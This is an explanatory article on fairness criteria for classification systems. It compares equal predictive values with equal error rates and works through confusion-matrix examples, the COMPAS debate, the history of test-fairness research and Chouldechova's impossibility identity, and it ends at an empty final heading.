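# Equal predictive values as a fairness criterion, and their conflict with equal error rates

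## What do predictive values and error rates measure?

Equal predictive values is a fairness standard for systems that label people. It requires each label to be correct equally often in every group. If 70% of the men whom a tool marks "high risk" go on to reoffend, then 70% of the women it marks "high risk" should too, and the "low risk" label should be equally reliable for both. Equal error rates, a rival standard, compares people with the same outcome. It requires the tool to wrongly mark "high risk" the same share of people in each group who will not reoffend, and to wrongly mark "low risk" the same share of those who will. These are separate requirements, and no system can meet both except in special cases.

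Organisations use such labels to screen job applications, decide on loans and select welfare claims for fraud investigation, according to Stanford's course book *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Concern about fairness predates the software, as psychometricians have studied since the 1960s whether educational tests predict performance fairly (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020, *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*). The subject became public when *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica, reported that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, had wrongly flagged Black defendants at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that about the same proportion of its flags were correct in each group.

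### Predictions and true outcomes

The simplest system makes a yes-or-no prediction about whether a person has some property. The property can be a present fact, such as a tumour or a false statement on a benefit claim, or a future event, such as a missed loan payment. People with a "yes" prediction are flagged, and everyone else is unflagged. The true outcome is whether the person actually has the property.

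Statisticians call the "yes" prediction positive, whether or not the predicted outcome is good. In the pretrial example of Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021), the positive case is a defendant who would be arrested again if released. *Parity Measures*, a chapter of another course book, uses a lending example in which the positive case is a borrower who would repay, so the "flagged" people are the ones who get loans. Both conventions are common. Anyone comparing false positive rates across studies has to check first which outcome is positive in each study, because a false positive is a needless detention in the pretrial example and a defaulted loan in the lending example.

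Two predictions and two true outcomes give four combinations, which people usually set out in a small table called a confusion matrix.

| | Has the property | Lacks the property |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | true positive | false positive |
| **Unflagged** | false negative | true negative |

Every person falls into exactly one cell. The left-hand column contains everyone who has the property, whatever the system predicted. Their share of the group is the base rate, which medical writers call prevalence. The base rate describes the group and does not depend on the system.

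### Four fractions and their denominators

Most of the argument about fairness concerns four fractions. Each is one cell of the confusion matrix divided by its row or column total.

| Measure | Who is counted | Out of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | flagged people who have the property | everyone flagged |
| Negative predictive value (NPV) | unflagged people who lack the property | everyone unflagged |
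| False positive rate (FPR) | flagged people who lack the property | everyone who lacks the property |
| False negative rate (FNR) | unflagged people who have the property | everyone who has the property |

As the last column of the table shows, each predictive value is a proportion of the people who received the same prediction, while each error rate is a proportion of the people who share the same true outcome. Let Y be the true outcome and Ŷ the prediction, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. PPV is P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1), the probability that a flagged person has the property. FPR is P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0), the probability that a person without the property is flagged. In each formula, we take what follows the bar as known.

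The complement of each fraction has its own name. One minus FNR is the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people with the property whom the system flags. Doctors call it sensitivity. One minus FPR is specificity. One minus NPV is the false omission rate, the share of unflagged people who have the property.

These numbers can differ widely for a single test. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the records of 2,162 men who had a prostate biopsy. The test was PSA density, the blood level of a prostate protein divided by the volume of the gland, and a value of 0.08 or more counted as positive. With the biopsy taken as the truth, 499 of the men had clinically significant cancer, a base rate of 23%. The test flagged 489 of those 499, so its TPR was 98% and its FNR 2%. It also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without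 such cancer, an FPR of 84%.

Predictive values are calculated along the rows of the table. The test flagged 1,889 men, of whom 489 had the cancer, a PPV of 26%. On its own, a positive result raised a man's chance of cancer only from 23% to 26%. A negative result was much more informative. Of the 273 unflagged men, 263 were free of significant cancer, an NPV of 96%, compared with 77% of all the men. The test caught 98% of cancers, but about three out of four positives were false alarms.

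The error rates also depend on the cutoff, because moving it reduces one kind of error and increases the other, even though the measurement stays the same. Raising the cutoff from 0.08 to 0.15 increased the share of cancers the test missed from 2% to 28%, but lowered its FPR from 84% to 43%. With a cutoff of 0.05, the test missed almost no cancers but flagged 97% of the men without significant cancer.

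People often confuse TPR and PPV, and medical training does not seem to prevent it. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems. Each problem gave a disease's prevalence and a test's sensitivity and specificity, and participants had to say how likely a patient who tested positive was to have the disease. Between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem. On a score that weighted each answer by the person's confidence in it, physicians did not do significantly better than students, though specialists and senior physicians did better than residents. The sample was small, and half of the problems required an exact percentage, so some of the errors may have been arithmetic. But participants were often confident in their wrong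 answers, which fits a misunderstanding of the question better than a miscalculation. The problems gave all their figures as percentages. Earlier research reviewed in the paper found that people do better with counts of people, which the example of groups A and B below uses.

### Who asks which question?

A caseworker reviewing welfare claims can see which claims were flagged but not which are fraudulent. She needs the PPV to know what share of the flagged claims will turn out to be fraudulent, and the NPV to judge whether it is safe to leave the unflagged claims alone. The false positive rate does not directly help her, because its denominator is the honest claimants, whom she cannot identify.

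By contrast, one of those honest claimants knows that he reported his income correctly but not whether the system will flag him. The FPR is his chance of being flagged. The proportion of the other flagged people who are guilty does not measure that chance.

Mitchell and colleagues make the same distinction, associating error rates with the viewpoint of the people a system judges, such as an "innocent" defendant, and predictive values with the viewpoint of the decision-maker, who has only the prediction. In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) call the share of wrong predictions among people with the same prediction "conditional use error", because officials in the field use the prediction. They call the share of wrong predictions among people with the same true outcome "conditional procedure error".

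Pairing officials with predictive values and individuals with error rates is a useful first guide, but which measure a person can use depends more on what they already know than on their role. Someone who knows the label but not the truth can use predictive values. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* notes that patients want the predictive value just as their doctors do. A patient with a positive result knows no better than her doctor whether she has the disease. Similarly, a defendant may intend to stay out of trouble, but he doesn't yet know whether he will be arrested in the next two years. Someone can ask about error rates once they know the truth, either because it concerns their own past conduct or because the two years are over.

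Who cares about false negatives depends on the setting. In fraud detection, a fraudulent claimant whom the system overlooks will not complain, but the public might, because it pays for the fraud. In lending, if repayment is the positive outcome, the false negatives are applicants who would have repaid but whom the bank turned away. The FNR then measures an error that the applicants themselves have reason to complain about.

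### One tool, two groups

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each. In group A, 500 people have the property, a base rate of 50%. In group B, 200 do, a base rate of 20%. An imaginary system, Tool 1, has the same error rates in both groups. It flags 80% of the people who have the property (so its FNR is 20%) and 20% of the people who lack it. Suppose also that everyone's true outcome is known, which is rare in practice.

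In group A the tool flags 400 of the 500 people with the property and 100 of the 500 without it.

| Group A | Has the property | Lacks the property | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| **Unflagged** | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

In group B it flags 160 of the 200 people with the property and 160 of the 800 without it.

| Group B | Has the property | Lacks the property | Total |
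|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 160 | 160 | 320 |
| **Unflagged** | 40 | 640 | 680 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Error rates, calculated down the columns, are the same in both groups. The tool wrongly flags one in five people without the property, both in A (100 of 500) and in B (160 of 800). It fails to flag one in five people with the property, both in A (100 of 500) and in B (40 of 200). Overall accuracy is also the same, since the tool classifies 800 of the 1,000 people in each group correctly.

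The predictive values, read along the rows, differ between the groups. A flag is more often correct in group A, where 400 of the 500 flagged people have the property (a PPV of 80%), than in group B, where 160 of the 320 do (50%). The absence of a flag is more often correct in B, where 640 of the 680 unflagged people lack the property (an NPV of 94%), than in A, where 400 of the 500 do (80%).

The 160 false positives in group B are 20% of the people in B who lack the property, the same share as in A. They are also 50% of the people in B whom the tool flagged, compared with 20% in A. Both of B's percentages have the same 160 people in the numerator but different denominators. An auditor who looked only at error rates would pass Tool 1 as even-handed, while one who looked only at predictive values would fail it, and both would have counted correctly.

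Berk and colleagues built a similar pair of tables for people released on parole, with rearrest as the positive outcome. They started with 1,000 imaginary women, half of whom were rearrested, and an algorithm with an FPR and an FNR of 40%. To get 1,500 men, they doubled the numbers of flagged and unflagged people who were rearrested and left the other counts unchanged. Both error rates stayed at 40%, but the PPV rose from 60% for the women to 75% for the men. The NPV fell from 60% to 43%, so most of the men predicted to avoid rearrest were rearrested.

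With the same error rates, a test can have a much lower PPV when the property it detects is rare. Hefter and colleagues repeat an example from the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, of a rapid coronavirus test with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 2%. If 1,000 people in 10,000 are infected, the test gives 800 true positives and 180 false positives, so its PPV is about 82%. If 5 people in 10,000 are infected, it gives 4 true positives and about 200 false positives, so its PPV is 2%.

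## What do equal predictive values require, and how do they differ from calibration?

Tool 1 had equal error rates, but its flag was correct for 80% of the people it flagged in group A and only 50% in group B. Predictive parity forbids that difference. It requires the PPV to be the same in every group. With G for a person's group, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B).

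The matching condition for unflagged people is equal NPV, which means P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 0) is the same in every group. A system that meets both conditions has equal predictive values.

An imaginary Tool 2 meets both in the same two groups.

| | A: has the property | A: lacks it | B: has the property | B: lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 480 | 120 | 160 | 40 |
| **Unflagged** | 20 | 380 | 40 | 760 |

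A flag from Tool 2 is correct 80% of the time in both group A (480 of 600) and group B (160 of 200). The absence of a flag is correct 95% of the time in both groups (380 of 400 in A and 760 of 800 in B). But the error rates differ, with an FPR of 24% in A and 5% in B, and an FNR of 4% in A and 20% in B.

Predictive parity is a weaker requirement because it covers only the people the tool flags. Suppose Tool 2 flagged only 100 people in group B, 80 of whom had the property. The PPV would still be 80% in both groups, but 120 of B's 900 unflagged people would have the property, and B's NPV would fall to 87%. If the property were a disease, a negative result would be less reliable in group B, and an auditor who checked only the PPV would not notice.

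The case for equal predictive values is that a label should mean the same thing for every group. A caseworker who sees a flag from Tool 2 can put the chance of fraud at 80%, and learning the claimant's group gives her no reason to change that figure. With Tool 1 she would have a reason, because a flag is much stronger evidence of fraud in group A than in group B. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) gives a hiring example. If 80% of the candidates whom a program invites from one group are qualified, but only 50% from another, recruiters will trust the invitation less for the second group and may carry that distrust into the interview.

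This guarantee covers only a user who knows nothing beyond the label and the group. Once the caseworker reads about the claimant's job and household in the file, group membership may become informative again. The guarantee also depends on the records of true outcomes. As Grazioso and colleagues point out, a perfect predictor always has equal predictive values, so if the recorded outcomes are biased, a system can meet the standard by reproducing the bias.

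### Names for the conditions

Equal PPV and equal NPV together mean that, given the prediction, the true outcome does not depend on the group, or Y ⊥ G | Ŷ. Many writers call this sufficiency, because once the prediction is known, the group adds no information about the outcome. Berk and colleagues call it conditional use accuracy equality. Swapping the outcome and the prediction gives Ŷ ⊥ G | Y, which is separation, or equal error rates.

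| Condition | Names in use |
|---|---|
| Equal PPV | predictive parity, equal probability model |
| Equal PPV and equal NPV | sufficiency, conditional use accuracy equality |
| Equal FPR and equal FNR | separation, equalized odds, error-rate balance |
| Equal TPR only | equal opportunity, conditional probability model |
| Equal FPR only | predictive equality |

The names are easy to mix up. "Predictive equality" is a condition on error rates, despite sounding like "predictive parity", which concerns predictive values. Even *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, a history of the subject by Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), gives "sufficiency" as another name for equalized odds in one list, although its comparison table correctly classes equalized odds as separation. With an unfamiliar paper, it is safer to check what the formula conditions on, which is written after the bar, than to trust the name.

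### Calibrated scores and cut-offs

Many systems give each person a score, and the organisation using the system then flags everyone above a cut-off. A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, a share s of the people with score s has the property. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a looser definition, which requires only that people with the same score have the property equally often in every group. A score could meet this definition even if only 30% of the people who scored 0.9 in each group had the property. The looser definition suits COMPAS, whose scores run from 1 to 10 and are not probabilities.

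Calibration is similar to predictive parity, but it compares outcomes between groups among people with the same score, whereas predictive parity compares them among everyone above the cut-off. A calibrated score can therefore violate predictive parity. With a calibrated score and a cut-off of 0.5, if everyone flagged in group A scores 0.9 and everyone flagged in group B scores 0.6, the PPV is 90% in A and 60% in B.

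This can happen even when the same score values occur in both groups. Suppose each group has 100 flagged people, all scoring either 0.9 or 0.6. In group A, 80 score 0.9 and 20 score 0.6, so 72 + 12 = 84 have the property. In group B, 20 score 0.9 and 80 score 0.6, so 18 + 48 = 66 have it. In general, when a score is calibrated within groups, a group's PPV is the average score of its flagged members. Predictive parity therefore holds only if the flagged members of each group have the same average score, which calibration does not ensure.

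No score can satisfy predictive parity at every cut-off when base rates differ, because a cut-off below the lowest score flags everyone, and each group's PPV then equals its base rate. Consistent with this, Chouldechova found that COMPAS scores were approximately calibrated across Black and white defendants but satisfied predictive parity only with a cut-off of 4 or higher.

The converse fails too. In the next example 200 people in each group score above the cut-off.

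| Score | A: people with the property | B: people with the property |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| 0.8 | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| **All flagged** | **140 of 200** | **140 of 200** |

The PPV is 70% in both groups, so predictive parity holds. If unflagged people all score 0.1 and 10% of them have the property in each group, the NPV is also equal. But the score is calibrated only in group A. Among flagged people in group B, those with the higher score are less likely to have the property. An official who sees only the flags can treat the groups alike, but one who relies on the scores will rank the flagged people in group B in the wrong order.

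When a score has only two values, one on each side of the cut-off, Chouldechova's version of calibration is the same condition as equal PPV and equal NPV, because the flag and the score carry the same information. Calibration within groups also requires each value to match the actual rate of the outcome among the people in each group who receive it. Tool 2 would meet this requirement if its output were 0.80 for a flag and 0.05 for no flag. Equal PPV alone would not be enough, because the lower value could be wrong for one of the groups.

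Calibration and predictive parity were easy to confuse in the COMPAS debate because COMPAS satisfied both at the cut-offs people were discussing. Chouldechova reports that Flores and colleagues answered ProPublica by showing that the scores were calibrated, whereas Northpointe answered by showing predictive parity. Grazioso and colleagues still group Chouldechova's theorem with results about calibration, although her proof concerns predictive parity. The word "sufficiency" adds to the confusion because writers apply it both to scores (Y ⊥ G | S, where S is the score) and to yes-or-no predictions (Y ⊥ G | Ŷ). A score can be sufficient when the prediction derived from it is not, as the 90% and 60% example shows.

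### The debate over fair tests, 1966 to 1976

Psychometricians had analyzed most of these distinctions by 1976. Hutchinson and Mitchell trace the debate to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, after which many people asked whether tests for jobs and college places discriminated on grounds the Act had outlawed.

Anne Cleary, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service, proposed an early statistical definition of test bias in 1966 and published it as an article in 1968. She fitted a common line predicting students' college grades from their test scores, and considered a test biased against a group if the line consistently predicted lower grades than the group's members earned. Cleary compared Black and white students at three colleges and found little evidence that the SAT, the American admissions test, was biased in this way. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades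 for Black students than they earned. Her criterion is a forerunner of calibration because it compares people with the same score, but it does not guarantee equal PPV.

Robert Thorndike objected in 1971 that a test could pass Cleary's check and still produce different false positive and false negative rates when the groups had different base rates. He proposed that colleges and employers admit people from each group in proportion to the share of the group who would succeed. If 50% of one group and 80% of another could do the job, the selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80. In this report's terms, the number flagged divided by the number who have the property must be the same in each group. That ratio equals TPR divided by PPV, so Thorndike's rule constrains the two measures jointly but neither one alone. Tool 1 fails the rule (1.0 in group A, 1.6 in group B), and so does Tool 2 (1.2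 and 1.0).

*Definition and measurement of selection bias* shows that a selection that satisfies the rule for the people accepted will usually violate it for the people rejected. Suppose 50% of the first group and 80% of the second could succeed, and an employer accepts 25% of the first and 40% of the second. The share accepted is half the share who could succeed in both groups, as Thorndike wanted. But the employer rejects 75% of the first group, which is 1.5 times the share who would fail, and 60% of the second, which is 3 times the share who would fail.

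Richard Darlington, also in 1971, showed how these ideas conflict by writing them all as correlations. Let a be the correlation between group and later performance, and b the correlation between test score and later performance. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, a fair test's scores have a correlation with group of a/b by Cleary's criterion and a by Thorndike's. A third criterion, under which group must make no difference to the scores of people who perform equally well, gives a × b. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, these correlations are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The three criteria agree only if the test predicts perfectly (b = 1) or the groups do not differ in performance (a = 0).

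When the variables follow a joint normal distribution, the a/b formula is equivalent to sufficiency and the a × b formula to separation. Darlington had therefore found the conflict behind the COMPAS dispute 45 years earlier, though for test scores and correlations rather than flags. His formulas also imply, oddly, that under Cleary's criterion, the worse a test predicts, the more strongly its scores may differ by group and still count as fair.

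Nancy Cole of the American College Testing Program proposed equal TPR in *Bias in Selection*, a 1972 report and 1973 article. She argued that applicants who would succeed if admitted should have the same chance of admission in every group. In one of her imaginary cases, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. The same line predicts success in both groups, so the test passes Cleary's check, but minority applicants have lower average scores, and 31% of them would succeed, compared with 50% of majority applicants. A single cut-off admits 4.5% of minority applicants and 23.9% of majority applicants. Giving applicants who would succeed the same 32% chance of admission in each group requires a lower cut-off for the minority, which admits 16.4% of all minority applicants.

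A test can measure an ability in the same way in two groups and still give unequal predictive values and error rates when someone uses a single cut-off to select people. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2015) analysed such tests in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*. If the groups differ in average ability but not in its spread, the PPV and TPR are higher in the group with the higher average, and the NPV and specificity are higher in the other group.

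Predictive parity appeared in Linn's *Fair Test Use in Selection* (1973). The criterion requires that, among the people selected, the same share succeed in each group. Linn described it without recommending it and credited it to earlier authors, apparently by mistake. One of the credited papers, by Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass, instead proposed that applicants who scored exactly at their group's cut-off should have the same chance of success across groups, whereas PPV averages over everyone above the cut-off. That difference matters a great deal when researchers use hit rates to look for discrimination.

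In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick considered two pairs of conditions. One was equal TPR and an equal true negative rate (one minus FPR), which together are error-rate balance. The other was equal PPV and equal NPV. They advocated neither pair because they thought each required unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell found that this reasoning relied on a mistaken belief that equal error rates were possible only with equal base rates. Tool 1 is a counterexample, with equal error rates at base rates of 50% and 20%. Tool 2 shows that equal predictive values do not require equal base rates either.

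Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration, which had to show that its selection of air traffic controllers was fair, compared three of the criteria by simulation. Lewis (1978), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, generated samples of 1,000 imaginary applicants, randomly assigned 100 in each sample to a "minority", and checked Thorndike's ratio, equal TPR and equal PPV. All three were about equally good at identifying the test as fair, and Lewis found no compelling statistical reason to prefer one. But both groups came from the same population, so their underlying base rates were equal, which is when the criteria are least likely to conflict. A more useful result is that, with samples of this size, the majority's PPV ranged from 0.86 to 1.20 times the minority's by chance alone.

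Hutchinson and Mitchell write that research on statistical definitions of test fairness seems to have stopped soon after 1976, with no agreement on which definition to use.

### More than two labels

When computer scientists took the subject up again, most of their definitions assumed a yes-or-no prediction. Many real decisions have more outcomes, such as a hospital's triage levels or a bank's credit tiers. Grazioso and colleagues extended predictive parity to any number of labels and groups. Their condition is

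P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, G = a) = P(Y = k | Ŷ = k, G = b)

for every label k and every pair of groups a and b. In other words, each label must be correct equally often in every group. They measure a violation by the largest gap for any label between any two groups.

Suppose a hospital sorts patients from three groups into three levels of urgency, and later finds that the labels were correct this often:

| Label | Group A | Group B | Group C |
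|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Urgent | 70% | 70% | 69% |
| Emergency | 80% | 78% | 50% |

The violation is 30 percentage points, the gap between groups A and C for the "emergency" label. An auditor who merged "urgent" and "emergency" into one category could miss it, because an urgent patient mislabelled as an emergency would then count as correct.

With two labels, this condition requires equal PPV and equal NPV, so it is stricter than ordinary predictive parity, though the two share a name. With three or more, it is weaker than sufficiency, which requires the whole mix of true outcomes behind each label to be the same across groups. For example, if the "urgent" label is right for 70% of the patients who receive it in both group A and group B, it satisfies the condition. But the other 30% might all be routine cases in group A and all be emergencies in group B, which sufficiency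 would forbid.

Grazioso and colleagues tested the measure on records of university students, with a model that predicted whether each student would drop out, remain enrolled or graduate. They formed groups by combining gender with international status. The largest gap was 0.63. When they merged two of the three outcomes, the gap fell to between 0.23 and 0.53, depending on which two they merged and whether they did so before or after training. They conclude that merging categories usually hides unfairness.

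That warning is fair for an auditor who checks only one outcome, but less convincing for one who checks all three in turn on the original model's predictions. The PPV for "dropout" against the rest is the share of "dropout" labels that are correct, so those three checks contain every number that goes into the new measure. The highest of the three was 0.53. The new measure was 0.63 because Grazioso and colleagues split the data into ten test sets and took the worst outcome in each before averaging, and the worst outcome was not always the same one. Taking the worst of several noisy gaps also raises the result, particularly when some groups are small.

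## Why can equal predictive values and equal error rates not both hold?

Tool 1 had equal error rates and unequal predictive values, and Tool 2 had the reverse. Careful design could not have given either tool both unless it made the tool almost infallible, because groups A and B have different base rates, 50% and 20%. Chouldechova proved the conflict for yes-or-no predictions with one line of algebra. Corbett-Davies and colleagues reached the same conclusion at about the same time, and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores.

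### Chouldechova's identity

Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN of them have the property and (1 − p)N lack it. The system flags a share 1 − FNR of the people with the property and a share FPR of the people without it, so

true positives = pN × (1 − FNR)

false positives = (1 − p)N × FPR.

The PPV also says how many false positives there are for each true one. If the PPV is 80%, there is one false positive for every four true positives, and in general the ratio is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the second line by the first gives the same ratio, and N cancels:

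[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV) / PPV.

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

The equation holds for any yes-or-no prediction in any group that contains people with and without the property, as long as at least one flag is correct. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are the same in both. Unless one of those factors is zero, the FPRs can then be equal only if p/(1 − p) is also equal, which means the base rates are equal.

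### The odds form

The same identity is easier to interpret in terms of odds. The odds of a property are the number of people who have it for each person who lacks it, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 and a probability of 50% is odds of 1. Turning the identity round gives

PPV/(1 − PPV) = [p/(1 − p)] × [TPR/FPR].

The left side is the odds that a flagged person has the property. The first factor on the right is the odds that a member of the group has the property, before taking the prediction into account. The second factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as likely the system is to flag someone with the property as someone without it. It measures how strongly a flag indicates the property.

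Tool 1's likelihood ratio is 4 in both groups (80% divided by 20%). In group A, the starting odds are 1, so the odds after a flag are 1 × 4 = 4, a PPV of 80%. In group B, the starting odds are 1/4, so the odds after a flag are 1/4 × 4 = 1, a PPV of 50%. Equal error rates make a flag equally strong evidence in both groups, but the PPVs differ because the starting odds differ.

Tool 2 reaches a PPV of 80% in both groups because its flag is stronger evidence in group B. The flag's likelihood ratio is 4 in A (96% divided by 24%) and 16 in B (80% divided by 5%), and this fourfold difference exactly offsets the fourfold difference in starting odds. A tool's likelihood ratios can differ between groups only if its error rates also differ.

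When the property is rare, a tool may be unable to reach the likelihood ratio needed for a decent PPV. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) considers arrests for violent felonies among defendants awaiting trial. In most US jurisdictions, between 2% and 5% of these defendants are arrested for one. At a base rate of 3%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to be right half the time, and published evaluations suggest that current tools reach between 2 and 6. In group B, with its base rate of 20%, a likelihood ratio of 4 is enough for the same PPV. Rescaling a tool's scores while keeping people in the same order does not help, because the likelihood ratio at the corresponding cut-off stays the same. A stricter cut-off will usually raise the ratio, but it will also lead to more misses.

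### Equal PPV and equal NPV together

Predictive parity means the error rates must differ somehow, but it does not determine which group has the higher FPR. Suppose Tool 2 flagged only 100 people in group A, 80 of them correctly. The PPV would still be 80% in both groups, but A's FPR would fall to 4%, below B's 5%, and A's FNR would rise to 84%. This is why Chouldechova writes only that the group with the higher base rate will "generally" have a higher FPR and a lower FNR.

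Requiring equal NPV as well removes the "generally". Let v be the PPV in both groups and w the false omission rate (1 − NPV). Assume that v is greater than w, so that flagged people are more likely than unflagged people to have the property. If the system flags a share q of a group, the group's base rate is a weighted average of v and w:

p = vq + w(1 − q), so q = (p − w)/(v − w).

Once v and w are set, the base rate alone determines how many people the system flags. The base rate must also lie between w and v. For example, no system could have Tool 2's false omission rate of 5% in a group with a base rate of 3%, because the people it left unflagged would have to be at higher risk than the group as a whole.

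The true positives are a share vq of the group and the false positives a share (1 − v)q. Dividing these by p and by 1 − p gives

TPR = v(p − w) / [p(v − w)]

FPR = (1 − v)(p − w) / [(1 − p)(v − w)].

The TPR and FPR both rise with p if the system makes some mistakes of each kind. The TPR can also be written as [v/(v − w)] × (1 − w/p), and w/p shrinks as p grows. In the formula for the FPR, p − w grows and 1 − p shrinks. So the group with the higher base rate always has the higher FPR and the lower FNR.

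For Tool 2, v is 0.80 and w is 0.05. The formulas give 60% flagged in A and 20% in B, and they reproduce the tool's FPRs (24% in A and 5% in B) and FNRs (4% and 20%). A less accurate tool produces wider gaps between the groups. Tool 3, applied to the same two groups, has a PPV of 60% and an NPV of 90% in each.

| Tool 3 | A: has the property | A: lacks it | B: has the property | B: lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
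| **Flagged** | 480 | 320 | 120 | 80 |
| **Unflagged** | 20 | 180 | 80 | 720 |

The tool's FPR is 64% in group A (320 of 500) and 10% in group B (80 of 800). Its FNR is 4% in A (20 of 500) and 40% in B (80 of 200). Half of group A has the property, so the tool has to flag nearly everyone who has it to bring the rate among unflagged people down to 10%. At a PPV of 60%, every three correct flags come with two wrong ones, so the 480 correct flags in A come with 320 false positives. Only 20% of group B has the property, so the tool can reach the same 10% rate by flagging just 200 people. The 80 people it misses are 10% of the unflagged people in B, but 40% of those who have the property.

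Chouldechova calculated how such gaps would affect sentences under a simple rule that gives flagged defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the groups' average penalties differ by the FPR gap times the difference between the maximum and minimum. If a flag from Tool 3 meant 12 months in prison and no flag meant none, people who would not reoffend would serve an average of 7.7 months in A and 1.2 in B. People who would reoffend would serve an average of 11.5 months in A and 7.2 in B. Group A does worse in both comparisons, although flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups.

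*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives an equation that covers systems meeting neither standard. One side is a weighted sum of the gaps between the groups in PPV, false omission rate, TPR and FPR. Each gap's weight depends on how many people it concerns and how evenly they are split between the groups. The other side is the product of two numbers. The first is the system's mean squared error when each label stands for the overall rate of the property among the people who receive it. The second is the difference between group A's share of the people with the property and its share of the people without it. In the running example, that difference is 33 percentage points (71% minus 38%) for every tool, so only accuracy can change the total.

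| | Total | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 0.050 | entirely on predictive values |
| Tool 2 | 0.030 | entirely on error rates |
| Tool 3 | 0.054 | entirely on error rates |

The gaps in this sum can be positive or negative, so one that disadvantages A can cancel one that disadvantages B, and a small total doesn't guarantee that each gap is small. But the equation shows that, at a given level of accuracy, shrinking the net gap in predictive values must enlarge the net gap in error rates.

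### The exceptions

Authors often list two exceptions, equal base rates and perfect prediction. Apart from one odd case, that list is correct when PPV and NPV must both be equal, but it leaves out other exceptions when only predictive parity is required.

Suppose the base rates differ, both lie strictly between 0% and 100%, and the error rates are equal. By the odds form, the PPVs must then differ unless FPR or TPR is zero. If the FPR is zero, every flag is correct and the PPV is 100% in both groups, whatever their base rates. The tool can still miss plenty of people. Suppose a fraud detector flags only claims with a forged document, and catches 250 of the 500 fraudulent claimants in group A and 100 of the 200 in group B without flagging anyone honest. Its FPR is 0%, its FNR 50% and its PPV 100% in both groups, so it satisfies predictive parity and error-rate balance while missing half the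 fraud. If instead the TPR is zero and the tool flags somebody, every flag is wrong and the PPV is 0% in both groups. This also satisfies both conditions, but nobody would want such a tool. (If it flags nobody, the PPV is undefined.)

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) leaves out both cases, stating that predictive parity and error-rate balance are possible together only with a perfect predictor or equal base rates. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, reach a similar conclusion by solving for the base rate:

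p = (PPV × FPR) / [PPV × FPR + (1 − PPV) × TPR].

If all three measures on the right are equal across groups, so is p. They note that under perfect prediction the formula becomes 0/0 and doesn't determine the base rates. But this also happens for the forged-document detector, because a PPV of 100% and an FPR of 0% are enough to make the formula 0/0. The general proposition in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes, 2020) allows no exceptions, so a perfect predictor contradicts it, though the paper mentions that case when discussing yes-or-no predictions.

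Adding equal NPV closes most of the gap. The forged-document detector has an NPV of 67% in A (500 of 750) and 89% in B (800 of 900). The odds form for unflagged people is

NPV/(1 − NPV) = [(1 − p)/p] × [(1 − FPR)/FNR],

and by the same reasoning, with equal error rates and unequal base rates, the NPVs can match only if the FNR is 0% or the FPR is 100%. Matching PPVs already required an FPR of 0% or an FNR of 100%. The only ways to meet both requirements are an FPR and FNR of 0%, which is perfect prediction, and an FPR and FNR of 100%, which is a tool that is always wrong. The second kind of tool becomes perfect if its user swaps the labels.

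Equal base rates make it possible to meet both standards but do not ensure it. Pollanen models two groups that commit violent offences at the same rate, one of them more heavily policed. People in that group who would not commit such an offence still have more arrests and other entries on their records. A tool that counts these entries mistakenly flags more of these people, so its PPV is lower in that group. In one worked example, the PPVs differ by a factor of six. The model is deliberately simple and assumes that heavier policing does not change the records of future offenders. If it added entries to their records too, the gap could be smaller.

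The proofs also depend on the true outcome being yes or no. Elzayn and Goldin construct a counterexample with a numerical outcome, which can be adapted to exam marks spread evenly from 0 to 100. A predictor forecasts only whether a student will land in the upper or lower half, and is always right. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half. Students predicted to land in the upper half average 75 in both groups, and students with the same mark always get the same prediction. Both kinds of fairness hold, even though group A averages 70 and group B 30, and the predictor does not identify anyone's exact mark. The example is a weaker exception than it looks, though, because the predictor is perfect at the yes-or-no question of which half a student is in.

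### Which criteria can hold together?

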